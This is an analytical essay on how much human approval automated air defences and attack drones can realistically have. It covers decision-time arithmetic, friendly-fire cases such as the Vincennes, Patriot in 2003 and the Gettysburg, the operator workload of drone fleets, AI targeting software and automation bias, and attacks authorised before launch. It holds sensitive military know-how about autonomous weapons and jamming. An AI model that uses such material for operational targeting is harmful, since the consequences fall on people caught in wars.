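A crew under missile attack can't choose its targets in advance, as a drone pilot often has before losing the link, because they appear only after the enemy fires. A person has seconds to approve a shot at a fast, low-flying missile, and no time at all against the fastest ones. But most of the weapons Russia and Ukraine launch at each other's cities are much slower and leave minutes for a decision. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since people approved most of the mistaken shots described below.

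### How many seconds a crew has

The horizon limits radar just as it limits a drone's radio link, so a ship can't see a low missile until it is fairly close. With heights in metres, the usual formula is:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√height of radar + √height of missile)

A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves at a distance of 27.6 km. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

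The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a steady track, and the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away with an interceptor that takes 5 seconds to get there. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the time left for a decision shrinks.

| Incoming weapon | Speed | Distance when seen | Time to impact | Time left to decide |
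|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack drone | 50 m/s | 30 km | 10 min | 8 min |
| Drone three times as fast | 150 m/s | 30 km | 3 min 20 s | 2.5 min |
| Sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s | 27.6 km | 92 s | 60 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 900 m/s | 27.6 km | 31 s | 10 s |
| Mach 6 missile (Work's example) | 2,000 m/s | 30 km | 15 s | none |

A practised operator can check a target's speed, height and identification signal and approve the shot in a minute. With ten seconds, the operator can still press the button but has hardly any time to notice that the software is wrong. If four supersonic missiles arrive together, one person has to split those ten seconds between them, which leaves 2.5 seconds for each. For the Mach 6 missile, the crew has to decide before it appears, by switching the defence to automatic.

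The deadline also depends on where the radar is, and a navy can sometimes gain decision time by putting one on an aircraft. From 3,000 metres up, the horizon for the same sea-skimming missile is about 235 km away. Even at 900 metres per second, the missile would take more than four minutes to cover that distance, though the radar would have to pick it out from the waves to give that much warning.

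On land, even a slow weapon can leave soldiers little time to respond if they spot it very late. An FPV drone flying at 80 km/h and first seen at 300 metres arrives in about 13 seconds, less than half the time a ship has against the supersonic missile.

Ballistic missiles are fast but fly much farther. Slides for a course on the Patriot air-defence system, published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), list flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven minutes for another. The battery can detect the missile during only part of that flight. Hawley worked on Patriot for 35 years, much of that time as an Army engineering psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he concludes that these engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly in each step.

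### Counting the decisions

The number of attacks is a different problem from their speed, because several people can share the work. Suppose 300 attack drones arrive in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to consider each one. That is 2.5 hours of work, so three people could manage if the drones came at regular intervals.

Suppose that 100 drones arrive within ten minutes. Three operators can consider 60 in that time, and the last drone in the queue waits nearly seven minutes. If the drones fly at 50 metres per second, that wait is just short enough for the defence to act in time. At 150 metres per second, the three operators could consider at most about 75 of the 100 before it was too late. Five operators would keep up at either speed.

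Russia's actual attacks would take operators surprisingly little time to review. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter's tally of official reports, lists 6,421 drones and at least 159 missiles in November 2026, compared with about 5,300 drones and 222 missiles in the CSIS figures for October 2025. If an operator spent 30 seconds on each drone, November's drones would take about 54 operator-hours, or less than two hours a day for the whole country. The largest attack involved 707 drones. If they had all arrived within two hours, three operators working without a pause could have considered every one.

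That estimate is too optimistic because drones bunch together and cross the areas of several crews, each of which may have to decide afresh. Someone in Kharkiv can't approve a shot in Odesa without seeing the same radar picture. Half a minute is also only long enough to glance at what the software reports, not to investigate it.

Ukraine's attacks on Russia are larger. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry claimed 15,800 drones shot down in November, or nearly 530 a day, compared with 118 a day at the start of the year. The record for one night was 1,441. One operator would need 12 hours to consider that many, so one person could in theory have kept up if the drones had come evenly over a 12-hour night. Owl Insight thinks the ministry almost certainly manipulates its figures heavily. The figures also leave out the drones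 that got through.

Mixed attacks are harder to defend against than these totals suggest. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026) reports that Russia used four ballistic missiles, 36 cruise missiles and more than 100 drones on 1 December 2026. A crew still dealing with slow drones may have no attention left when a missile appears. The defender can keep some people free for missiles, or let software engage the missiles while people decide whether to engage the drones.

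Russia is also making its drones faster. Myronyshena (2026), in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*, reported a rise from about 530 jet-powered drones in August to more than 2,730 in September, of which Ukraine intercepted about 55 percent. The Ukrainian prime minister's forecast of 6,500 for November was far too high. Owl Insight counts 2,809 that month and reports that Ukraine shot down 2,062 of them, or 73 percent, compared with 89 percent of the slower drones.

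So a jet-powered drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through. Shorter decision times may explain some of the difference, but a faster drone is also harder to catch and passes through a gun's range sooner. If the September and November counts are comparable, the defenders improved a lot in two months.

### What interceptor drones automate

Ukraine shoots down many attack drones with interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram their targets or explode beside them. Using interceptors makes pilots scarcer than operators to approve each interception. If a pilot spends ten minutes on each interception and an operator spends 30 seconds approving it, 300 attack drones require 50 hours of flying and 2.5 hours of approval. Automating the flying would save twenty times as much work as automating the approval.

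Makers of interceptor drones have mostly worked on automating flight. Typically, radar data guide the interceptor close to the intruder, then a pilot locks on and terminal guidance steers it the rest of the way, as on strike drones. Even if software also assigned targets and launched the interceptors, a crew could still approve each interception of a slow drone, because they would have minutes to decide.

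### Automatic and supervised modes

Air-defence crews can usually choose how much to delegate. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery doesn't fire until an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, switching to automatic mode changes the battery from a semi-autonomous weapon to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

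Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person had given permission, Safeguard's computer controlled the battle, which made sense in a nuclear war. Because Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft, the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks apparent success made the Army complacent. He complains that the mode is almost all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the system.

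Aegis, the system that links the radar and missiles on many American warships, is more adjustable than the Phalanx gun, which does everything itself in automatic mode. An Aegis crew can approve each shot or enter rules under which the ship engages certain tracks by itself. A crew member normally gives the command to launch Iron Dome's interceptors, but the system leaves the crew with far fewer decisions by ignoring rockets bound for empty ground.

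### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, but he was mostly watching the gunboats and made the final decision in under a minute.

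The mistake began with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends an aircraft a radio query and reads the code it sends back. An operator selected the airliner on his console but left the IFF reader pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The reader probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he concluded that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. A sailor checked the published flight schedule and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the failed search partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

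One of the crew then reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing the whole time. The large displays in front of the captain couldn't show changing altitude, and his air-defence officer didn't check the small readout at his own console. The investigators suspected "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a crew expecting an attack had unconsciously made the evidence fit that expectation.

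The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But they found that he had acted prudently on what his crew told him, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, thought the last altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also reviewed them and doubted that the report was decisive.

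This is good evidence that people under stress can misread correct data from a machine. It is weaker evidence for letting the machine decide, because Aegis had the correct altitude but, as Crowe pointed out, could not identify the type of aircraft. A system programmed to attack any aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would also have fired. The crew also had several times as long to decide as a supersonic missile would allow, yet nobody used that time to check the key report.

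Failing to fire in time can also be deadly. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby and never fired. The captain of the USS Vincennes had that attack in mind a year later, when his ship shot down an Iranian airliner.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot did its main job well in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, certainly destroying eight and probably the ninth. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

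A British Tornado was returning to Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. Patriot's criteria for such missiles covered models from around the world rather than only those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery had not loaded a second set of IFF codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

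A person launched the missile, with about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its path was changing. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

That training reflects how many people a missed missile could kill. According to the course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, not launching could cause thousands of deaths, while a mistaken launch would cause fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken launch would kill ten, firing would save lives on average even if the chance of a real missile were only a little above 1 percent. But those figures don't fit every threat. If an anti-radiation missile would kill ten soldiers at the battery, and the aircraft might have two people aboard, firing would save lives on average only if the chance of a real missile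 were above about 17 percent. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, and a missile could kill 1,000, that threshold is 22 percent.

After the loss of the Tornado, according to Hawley, commanders tried to add a human check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot was killed.

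Human approval was required to fire on the Tornado, but with the F/A-18 people could only step in to stop the system from firing. The officer had either forgotten or never known which mode the batteries were in, so he didn't understand what his order would do, and the attempt to restore human control failed.

The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to one for every 20,500 sorties, but Hawley counts only 11 engagements in total, so almost one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Real targets were so rare, as they would be on a road full of civilian traffic, that a tiny error rate produced a large share of wrong attacks.

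The Board recommended more operator oversight and control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that advised crews to run Patriot manually and warned against "autonomous fire units", which here almost certainly meant batteries fighting without contact with headquarters.

As an immediate remedy, the Air Force went further and took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to ask for permission before stopping a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the change, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

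Having a person supervise an automatic system is not an easy solution either. A general described the job to Hawley as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley argues that people are very bad at staying alert for hours and then understanding a situation in seconds, and that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is effectively automatic. The Army has since taught its crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley still found their training too short.

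### Mistaken shots since 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it. The other missile missed by one or two aircraft lengths.

The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF was faulty and the watch didn't know it. The data link with other ships and aircraft had repeatedly failed. The ship had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before it fired, and a radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone on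 the radio told them to stop shooting, but the battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, by which time both missiles had finished their flights.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg's mistake to too little joint training, too little challenge from others aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. Task & Purpose quotes the investigators as calling the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". But the Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis. The Vincennes crew got the altitude wrong although their equipment had it right, whereas the Gettysburg crew didn't discover that their equipment had failed. An automatic mode using the same bad data could easily have made the same mistake.

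Three days later a Russian air-defence missile hit an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack, and 38 people died. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin acknowledged Russia's part and blamed both the drones and a technical fault in the air-defence system.

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian missile and drone attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, and all six crew members survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed later reports suggesting that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot responding to the drones fired the missiles. If so, the mistake was mainly human, but Air Data News noted that neither government had confirmed which weapon shot down the jets.

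### From missiles to vehicles

Defending a ship against missiles is about the strongest case for automation in war. A missile has nobody aboard and can't surrender, and it will probably hit if the crew does nothing. The crew knows what it is defending, can limit automatic fire to one area and a short period, and sits beside the controls.

The accidents show that this advantage shrinks when friendly or civilian aircraft are in the same airspace. Defenders can regain some of it by agreeing on safe corridors for returning pilots, as the Defense Science Board recommended, and by programming their weapons to match. This takes coordination that the Tornado's crew didn't have. They followed the published return procedure, but whoever wrote it hadn't considered where the Patriot batteries were. On land, an army has no comparable way to tell every civilian behind enemy lines which road to use.

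The argument from speed is also hard to apply to attacks on trucks, since waiting usually means only a missed opportunity. Mobile missile launchers are a harder case. In 1988 Crowe said the Silkworm, a shore-based anti-ship missile, could be ready to launch within a few minutes and then reach its target within seconds. A navy facing many such launchers might want drones to hunt them without waiting for approval. The attack would be urgent and might be called defensive, but the target would still be a vehicle with people in or near it, and it might be hard to tell from other trucks.

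Autonomous fire is easier to accept in guns that protect soldiers from FPV drones. The soldiers may have only 13 seconds to react, and the target is again an unoccupied weapon flying toward them. The main dangers are stray bullets and shooting down friendly drones, which can look much like the enemy's. The directive already exempts such guns from senior review when they are supervised and protect bases or crewed vehicles.

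Horowitz cites the Phalanx as a precedent, but its record against missiles doesn't show how often software would mistake a civilian van for a military one. An army would need to test that separately, on roads with ordinary traffic, and should set a high standard. In 2003, two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties led the Air Force to take away Patriot's authority to fire.

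## How many weapons and targets one person can authorize

Deciding whether to attack is only a small part of the work in a typical drone strike, so an army that is short of people gains far more by automating the flying than by automating the decision. Human approval slows an army down when many weapons reach their targets at once, or when software proposes targets faster than people can check them. Even then, the army has options other than removing human approval.

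### Who does what in a drone crew

The CSIS analysts Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind one FPV drone strike. Software can already do much of the pilot's work and some of the sensor operator's, but an engineer still has to fit the warhead. The commander's decision is the only part of the crew's work that an army can't automate without turning the drone into an autonomous weapon.

Approval is probably the shortest task in a mission. Suppose the pilot, the sensor operator and the engineer each work for half an hour, and the commander spends two minutes deciding. Approval then takes 2 of the 92 minutes of combined work. If the commander instead needs ten minutes to find out who else is in the area, approval takes a tenth of the total.

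Better guidance also saves labour because fewer drones miss. At the midpoints of the hit rates Bondar collected, onboard guidance cuts crew time per hit by about four fifths, and a person still picks every target.

The same holds for the whole front. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that 200,000 drones take off every month. If a commander spent five minutes on each, that would take about 16,700 hours, or the work of roughly 100 people on 40-hour weeks. The real number of people would be several times higher, because each commander would have to know one stretch of the front and be free at the right moment. But pilots, engineers and sensor operators would still far outnumber these commanders.

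### The fan-out estimate

How many drones can one such person serve? Researchers who study robots call this number fan-out. The usual formula comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), by Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it. One robot therefore takes up this share of the person's attention:

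interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A drone that needs one minute of attention after every nine minutes alone takes a tenth of an operator's time, so one operator can handle ten. A car needs its driver almost constantly, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is one.

The "+ 1" is correct only if the robot keeps doing something useful while the person attends to it. In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divided activity time (how long a robot makes progress after a command) by interaction time. A drone that circles uselessly during the minute a person attends to it is active for only nine minutes, so the number of drones one person can control falls from ten to nine.

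They made the change because their first measurements of neglect time were much longer than the time people actually left the robots alone. Users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or gave a robot shorter tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. Fan-out thus depends partly on trust, so an operator who trusts the software too much will appear able to supervise more drones.

Interaction time also grows as the fleet gets larger. Before giving a command, the operator has to notice which robot needs help, remember what it was doing and work out the problem. Better screens can speed up some of these steps, but probably not the judgment of whether a vehicle is military.

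### When several drones need an answer at once

If each drone needs a tenth of an operator's time, ten drones need all of it. In a standard queueing model, each drone operates alone for about nine minutes and then needs the operator for about one, with both times varying randomly. Under those assumptions, each drone in a fleet of ten waits an average of about two minutes before the operator turns to it. With five drones, the average wait is about half a minute.

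Authorizing an attack is harder than in this model because commanders often want their weapons to arrive together. If ten drones find targets at the same moment and one person takes a minute to decide on each, the last drone waits nine minutes for its turn. A truck driving at 36 km/h covers 5.4 km in that time.

An operator whose average workload is low can still face several alerts at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning manual tasks, estimated from measurements of single robots that ten would occupy one operator for 8.5 to 31 percent of the time. It adds that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

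Experiments have mostly produced lower numbers than ten:

- Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated search robots, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014).
- In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't.
- Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that waiting times cut the number of drones an operator could control by 36 percent, even when the software acted by itself unless the operator objected. That would turn ten drones into six.

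Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operator was busier. In the model from Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, adding vehicles past some point reduces what the mission achieves.

Newer software may let one person supervise more drones. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, timed pilots and found that each drone needed their attention about every 263 seconds. Sending a recharged drone back up took 5 seconds, taking manual control 38 and replanning a route 51. Because half of these tasks were take-offs, the formula gives between nine and twelve drones per pilot. But no pilot in that study had to decide whether to destroy something. If each drone needed three minutes of thought every 263 seconds, an operator could handle only one.

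### Few swarms so far

A swarm could ease the load, since one command would reach many drones that then coordinate among themselves. In March 2025, Bondar's study for CSIS described swarming in Ukraine as limited to small-scale experiments. Nobody had yet developed drones that communicate, decide and adapt together. In July 2026, she and Mande wrote that each drone still typically needed its own pilot. Drones were then carrying out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

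Ukraine and Russia have mostly managed to use drones in large numbers by training a great many crews. This shows that an army can use huge numbers of drones without letting them choose their own targets, though doing so takes a lot of people. It tells us little about how well one person could supervise a real swarm. A swarm also needs radio links between its drones, and an enemy can jam those too, although the shorter distances make them harder to jam.

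### Software that proposes targets

Orchestration software has spread faster than swarms. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines reports from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and it helps units keep track of whose drone is where. Bondar and Mande think that Ukraine's roughly 400 types of drone would be impossible to manage without it. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

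Palantir's Maven Smart System, the American counterpart to Delta, is more directly a tool for finding targets. The Pentagon made it a formal program in March 2026. Bondar and Mande consider it less suited than Delta to directing thousands of drones, because it was meant for intelligence and targeting.

Target-finding software can outpace the people who check its output. Avengers, the Ukrainian program that searches drone video, takes 2.2 seconds to find a piece of equipment. If it found equipment continuously, it would identify over 1,600 pieces an hour, while a person who spent 30 seconds on each could check 120. However, a commander needs to approve only as many targets as there are weapons to hit them.

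*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows used to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. That averages about one target every three minutes, but the average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. With 42 people on 12-hour shifts, one person could have spent an hour on each, and planners may have studied many fixed sites long before the war.

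Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Whether this is reassuring depends on which work he meant. If AI sorts satellite pictures in seconds, people have more time for judgment, unless commanders use the time saved to attack more targets.

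*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, warns that algorithms may speed up war and reduce human judgment to a procedure. According to the paper, outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, probably caused a strike on an Iranian school in the same war. The speed of review still matters, because someone who confirms a target in seconds has no chance to look for newer evidence.

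### Deciding and merely confirming

Members of Congress heard testimony on the issue in Washington on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which both campaign on the issue. Another was Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who had earlier said at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that the scale of AI targeting in the Iran war set it apart.

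Part of the concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. One example is the Patriot crew that trusted its system's classification of a British Tornado. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the bias is strongest in the situations where armies most want autonomy. This is plausible, because a person with little time and too much data has the most reason to rely on the software.

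Critics often cite Lavender, a program that Israel used to generate targets in Gaza. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes the magazine +972, whose sources said that the software had "pushed aside" people's role in identifying Palestinians as fighters. Responsible Statecraft writes that approval times shrank to a few seconds. It also cites +972, so the two accounts aren't independent.

Someone who clicks "approve" after three seconds may legally count as the human who authorized the attack. In practice, that person decides only if they have enough time, some evidence beyond the software's own summary, and the freedom to refuse. Dorsey, Bo and colleagues therefore question the assumption that targeting software merely informs human decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes, among other safeguards, keeping speed and scale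 within users' cognitive capacities.

An army could test whether its reviewers meet that standard by slipping known mistakes into an exercise and counting how many they catch. If 100 of 2,000 proposals are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the mistakes let 20 through, while reviewers who catch 10 percent let 90 through. The share of proposals they reject is a poor measure, because a low share could mean either careless reviewers or excellent software.

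Congress may also tighten the rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in June (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. The requirement resembles Bondar and Mande's proposal to treat software that directs weapons as a weapon.

### What to do about a backlog

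Suppose software marks 60 vehicles in an hour of fighting and a proper check takes five minutes per vehicle. One person would need five hours to check them all. An army has four ways to deal with this backlog.

A military can attack more slowly. One person would approve attacks on 12 of the 60 vehicles in the first hour, and many of the other 48 might drive away. Waiting usually matters much less when the targets are bridges or depots, which don't move.

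It can assign more reviewers. Five would be just enough if the proposals came at regular intervals. With random arrivals, seven would keep the average wait under a minute, as long as whoever is free takes the next proposal. NASA has examined a similar arrangement, in which a team of remote pilots shares a larger number of civilian aircraft, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. The reviewers don't need to be near the front, but they do need training and a working link.

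One person can approve targets in groups. If 60 vehicles travel in five convoys, five decisions of five minutes each take 25 minutes. Under the US directive, drones sent against a convoy that a person has selected still count as semi-autonomous. But a bus or an ambulance among the trucks may get much less attention than it would alone. If the person instead permits attacks on every vehicle of a certain class, nobody has seen the particular vehicles before approving the attacks.

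Or it can drop approval, which saves the five hours. But if one mark in 20 is wrong, three of the 60 attacks hit the wrong vehicle and nobody has a chance to stop them.

A shortage of people is a weak reason for that last step today. Sixty FPV attacks an hour would occupy 30 crews flying two missions each, or 90 to 180 people by the CSIS count, so seven reviewers would add at most 8 percent. If software took over the flying and the sensor work, reviewers could become one of the largest groups still involved, and commanders who wanted to reduce staff further would have few other jobs to cut.

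## Authority to attack granted before the link is lost

An army that expects to lose contact with a weapon can approve its attacks before launch. This pre-delegated authority is the main compromise between approving each attack and leaving the choice to the machine, and Horowitz, the ICRC, and Petraeus and Flanagan all accept it in some form. The risk of a mistaken attack depends largely on how the commander limits the target type, area, time and number of attacks. A machine permitted to hit tanks in an empty valley for ten minutes has far fewer chances to make a mistake than one permitted to hit trucks along a main road all afternoon.

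### What the order has to settle

Suppose a commander wants to send drones to attack armoured vehicles on a road 30 km away, behind enemy lines, and expects jamming to cut the link before the drones arrive.

The type of target has to be one the drone's sensors can recognize, but those sensors often can't tell whose side a vehicle is on. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so software that recognized every T-72 correctly could still attack a friendly one.

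The commander therefore has to choose an area where any tank should be the enemy's, such as a stretch of road deep behind enemy lines. But the drone can keep its attacks inside that area only if it knows where it is, and an enemy who jams the control link may well jam satellite navigation too. If the drone's estimate of its position drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown, the estimate will be off by 600 metres after 30 km. The commander can allow for this by drawing the boundary 600 metres further in, or the drone can hold fire whenever it cannot confirm its position.

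Time is the easiest limit to enforce because it needs only an onboard clock. A small drone's battery soon runs out anyway, but a Harpy can search for up to nine hours, so the commander's time limit matters much more for weapons like it.

A drone with one warhead can attack only once, so the number of drones launched limits the number of attacks. If a commander wants to launch forty drones but allow at most ten attacks, the drones must keep a shared count. Drones that cannot communicate with one another cannot do this, so the commander would have to launch only ten.

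Conditions about the scene of an attack are the hardest to enforce. Some need only a map, such as Petraeus and Flanagan's rule that a person must confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Nobody can confirm a target without a link, so the rule then has to become a ban on attacking within that distance. Other conditions require the software to understand what it sees, such as a rule to hold fire if people are standing near the target vehicle or if its crew is surrendering. An engineer with Ukraine's Nemesis brigade found soldiers on foot extremely hard to recognize without advanced optics, so a cheap drone probably couldn't reliably apply even the rule about bystanders.

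### Mines, torpedoes and air defence

Armed forces have given weapons authority to attack in advance for more than a century. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target.

A time limit built into a weapon is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. Out of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after a month, and up to ten could still work after four months.

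Homing torpedoes search for their targets. The American Mark 24, which entered combat in 1943, circled after an aircraft dropped it and homed in on the sound of a submarine's propeller. Navies can set many later anti-submarine torpedoes to stay below a chosen depth, which protects surface ships without requiring the torpedo to identify them.

The US directive treats such homing weapons as semi-autonomous provided the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets an operator has selected. A torpedo dropped close to a submarine the crew has just located would normally qualify, but one sent to patrol a strait for any submarine would not.

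Air-defence crews work under standing permissions that headquarters can change during a battle. In American practice, "weapons free" lets a crew fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly, while "weapons tight" lets it fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. A crew that has lost contact with headquarters can still follow these permissions, but people decide how they apply to each aircraft.

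An Aegis crew can go further by entering rules for automatic fire, which nobody has to apply to each track. Each rule, which the Navy calls a doctrine statement, lists conditions such as a track's speed, height, distance, direction and identity. A statement might cover anything that approaches from the north at over 250 metres per second, flies below 100 metres and gives no friendly reply.

This is the closest precedent for a drone authorized in advance to attack, but the crew stays beside the controls and can withdraw permission at any time. A drone that has lost its link will continue under its original permission even if the commander has changed their mind.

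### What the weapon does without its link

A weapon's designers have to decide what it will do when contact breaks. Civilian camera drones commonly fly home, hover or land, and an armed drone can do the same, though each choice has a cost:

- **Return.** The army keeps the drone, but it has to find its way back and may bring live explosives to its own crew. If every drone turns back when jammed, a jammer also becomes a complete defence.
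- **Wait.** The drone circles or holds its course in the hope of regaining contact, which uses up the battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down.
- **Land.** The attack ends, but a live warhead is left on the ground for the enemy or a child to find.
- **Destroy itself.** The enemy cannot capture a working drone, though the explosion may hurt people below and the mechanism can fail.
- **Continue.** The attack may still succeed, but nobody can stop it.

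A drone that continues its mission after losing its link is an autonomous weapon only if it searches for a new target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their course and rank targets by themselves, even after losing the signal. Russia's V2U loitering munition can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

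A sensible design would probably combine these behaviours. A drone that loses contact on the way could turn back, one that has locked on could finish its attack, and one authorised to search could keep searching until its time limit and then disable itself.

The designers also have to decide how long a signal must be missing before the link counts as lost. The guided Ukrainian drone whose video Russian forces intercepted lost its signal several times early in the flight and recovered, so a drone that turned back at the first interruption would abandon many missions it could have completed. But if losing the link allows a drone to choose its own targets, an enemy can end human supervision for as long as they keep jamming. Having the commander grant that authority before launch is safer than letting the drone gain it whenever reception is poor.

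### Always and never

Nuclear planners faced a similar problem decades earlier. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described it as the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off without it. Many measures that help with one goal hurt the other. A coded lock stops a rogue officer from using a warhead, but it also stops a loyal officer if the code cannot get through.

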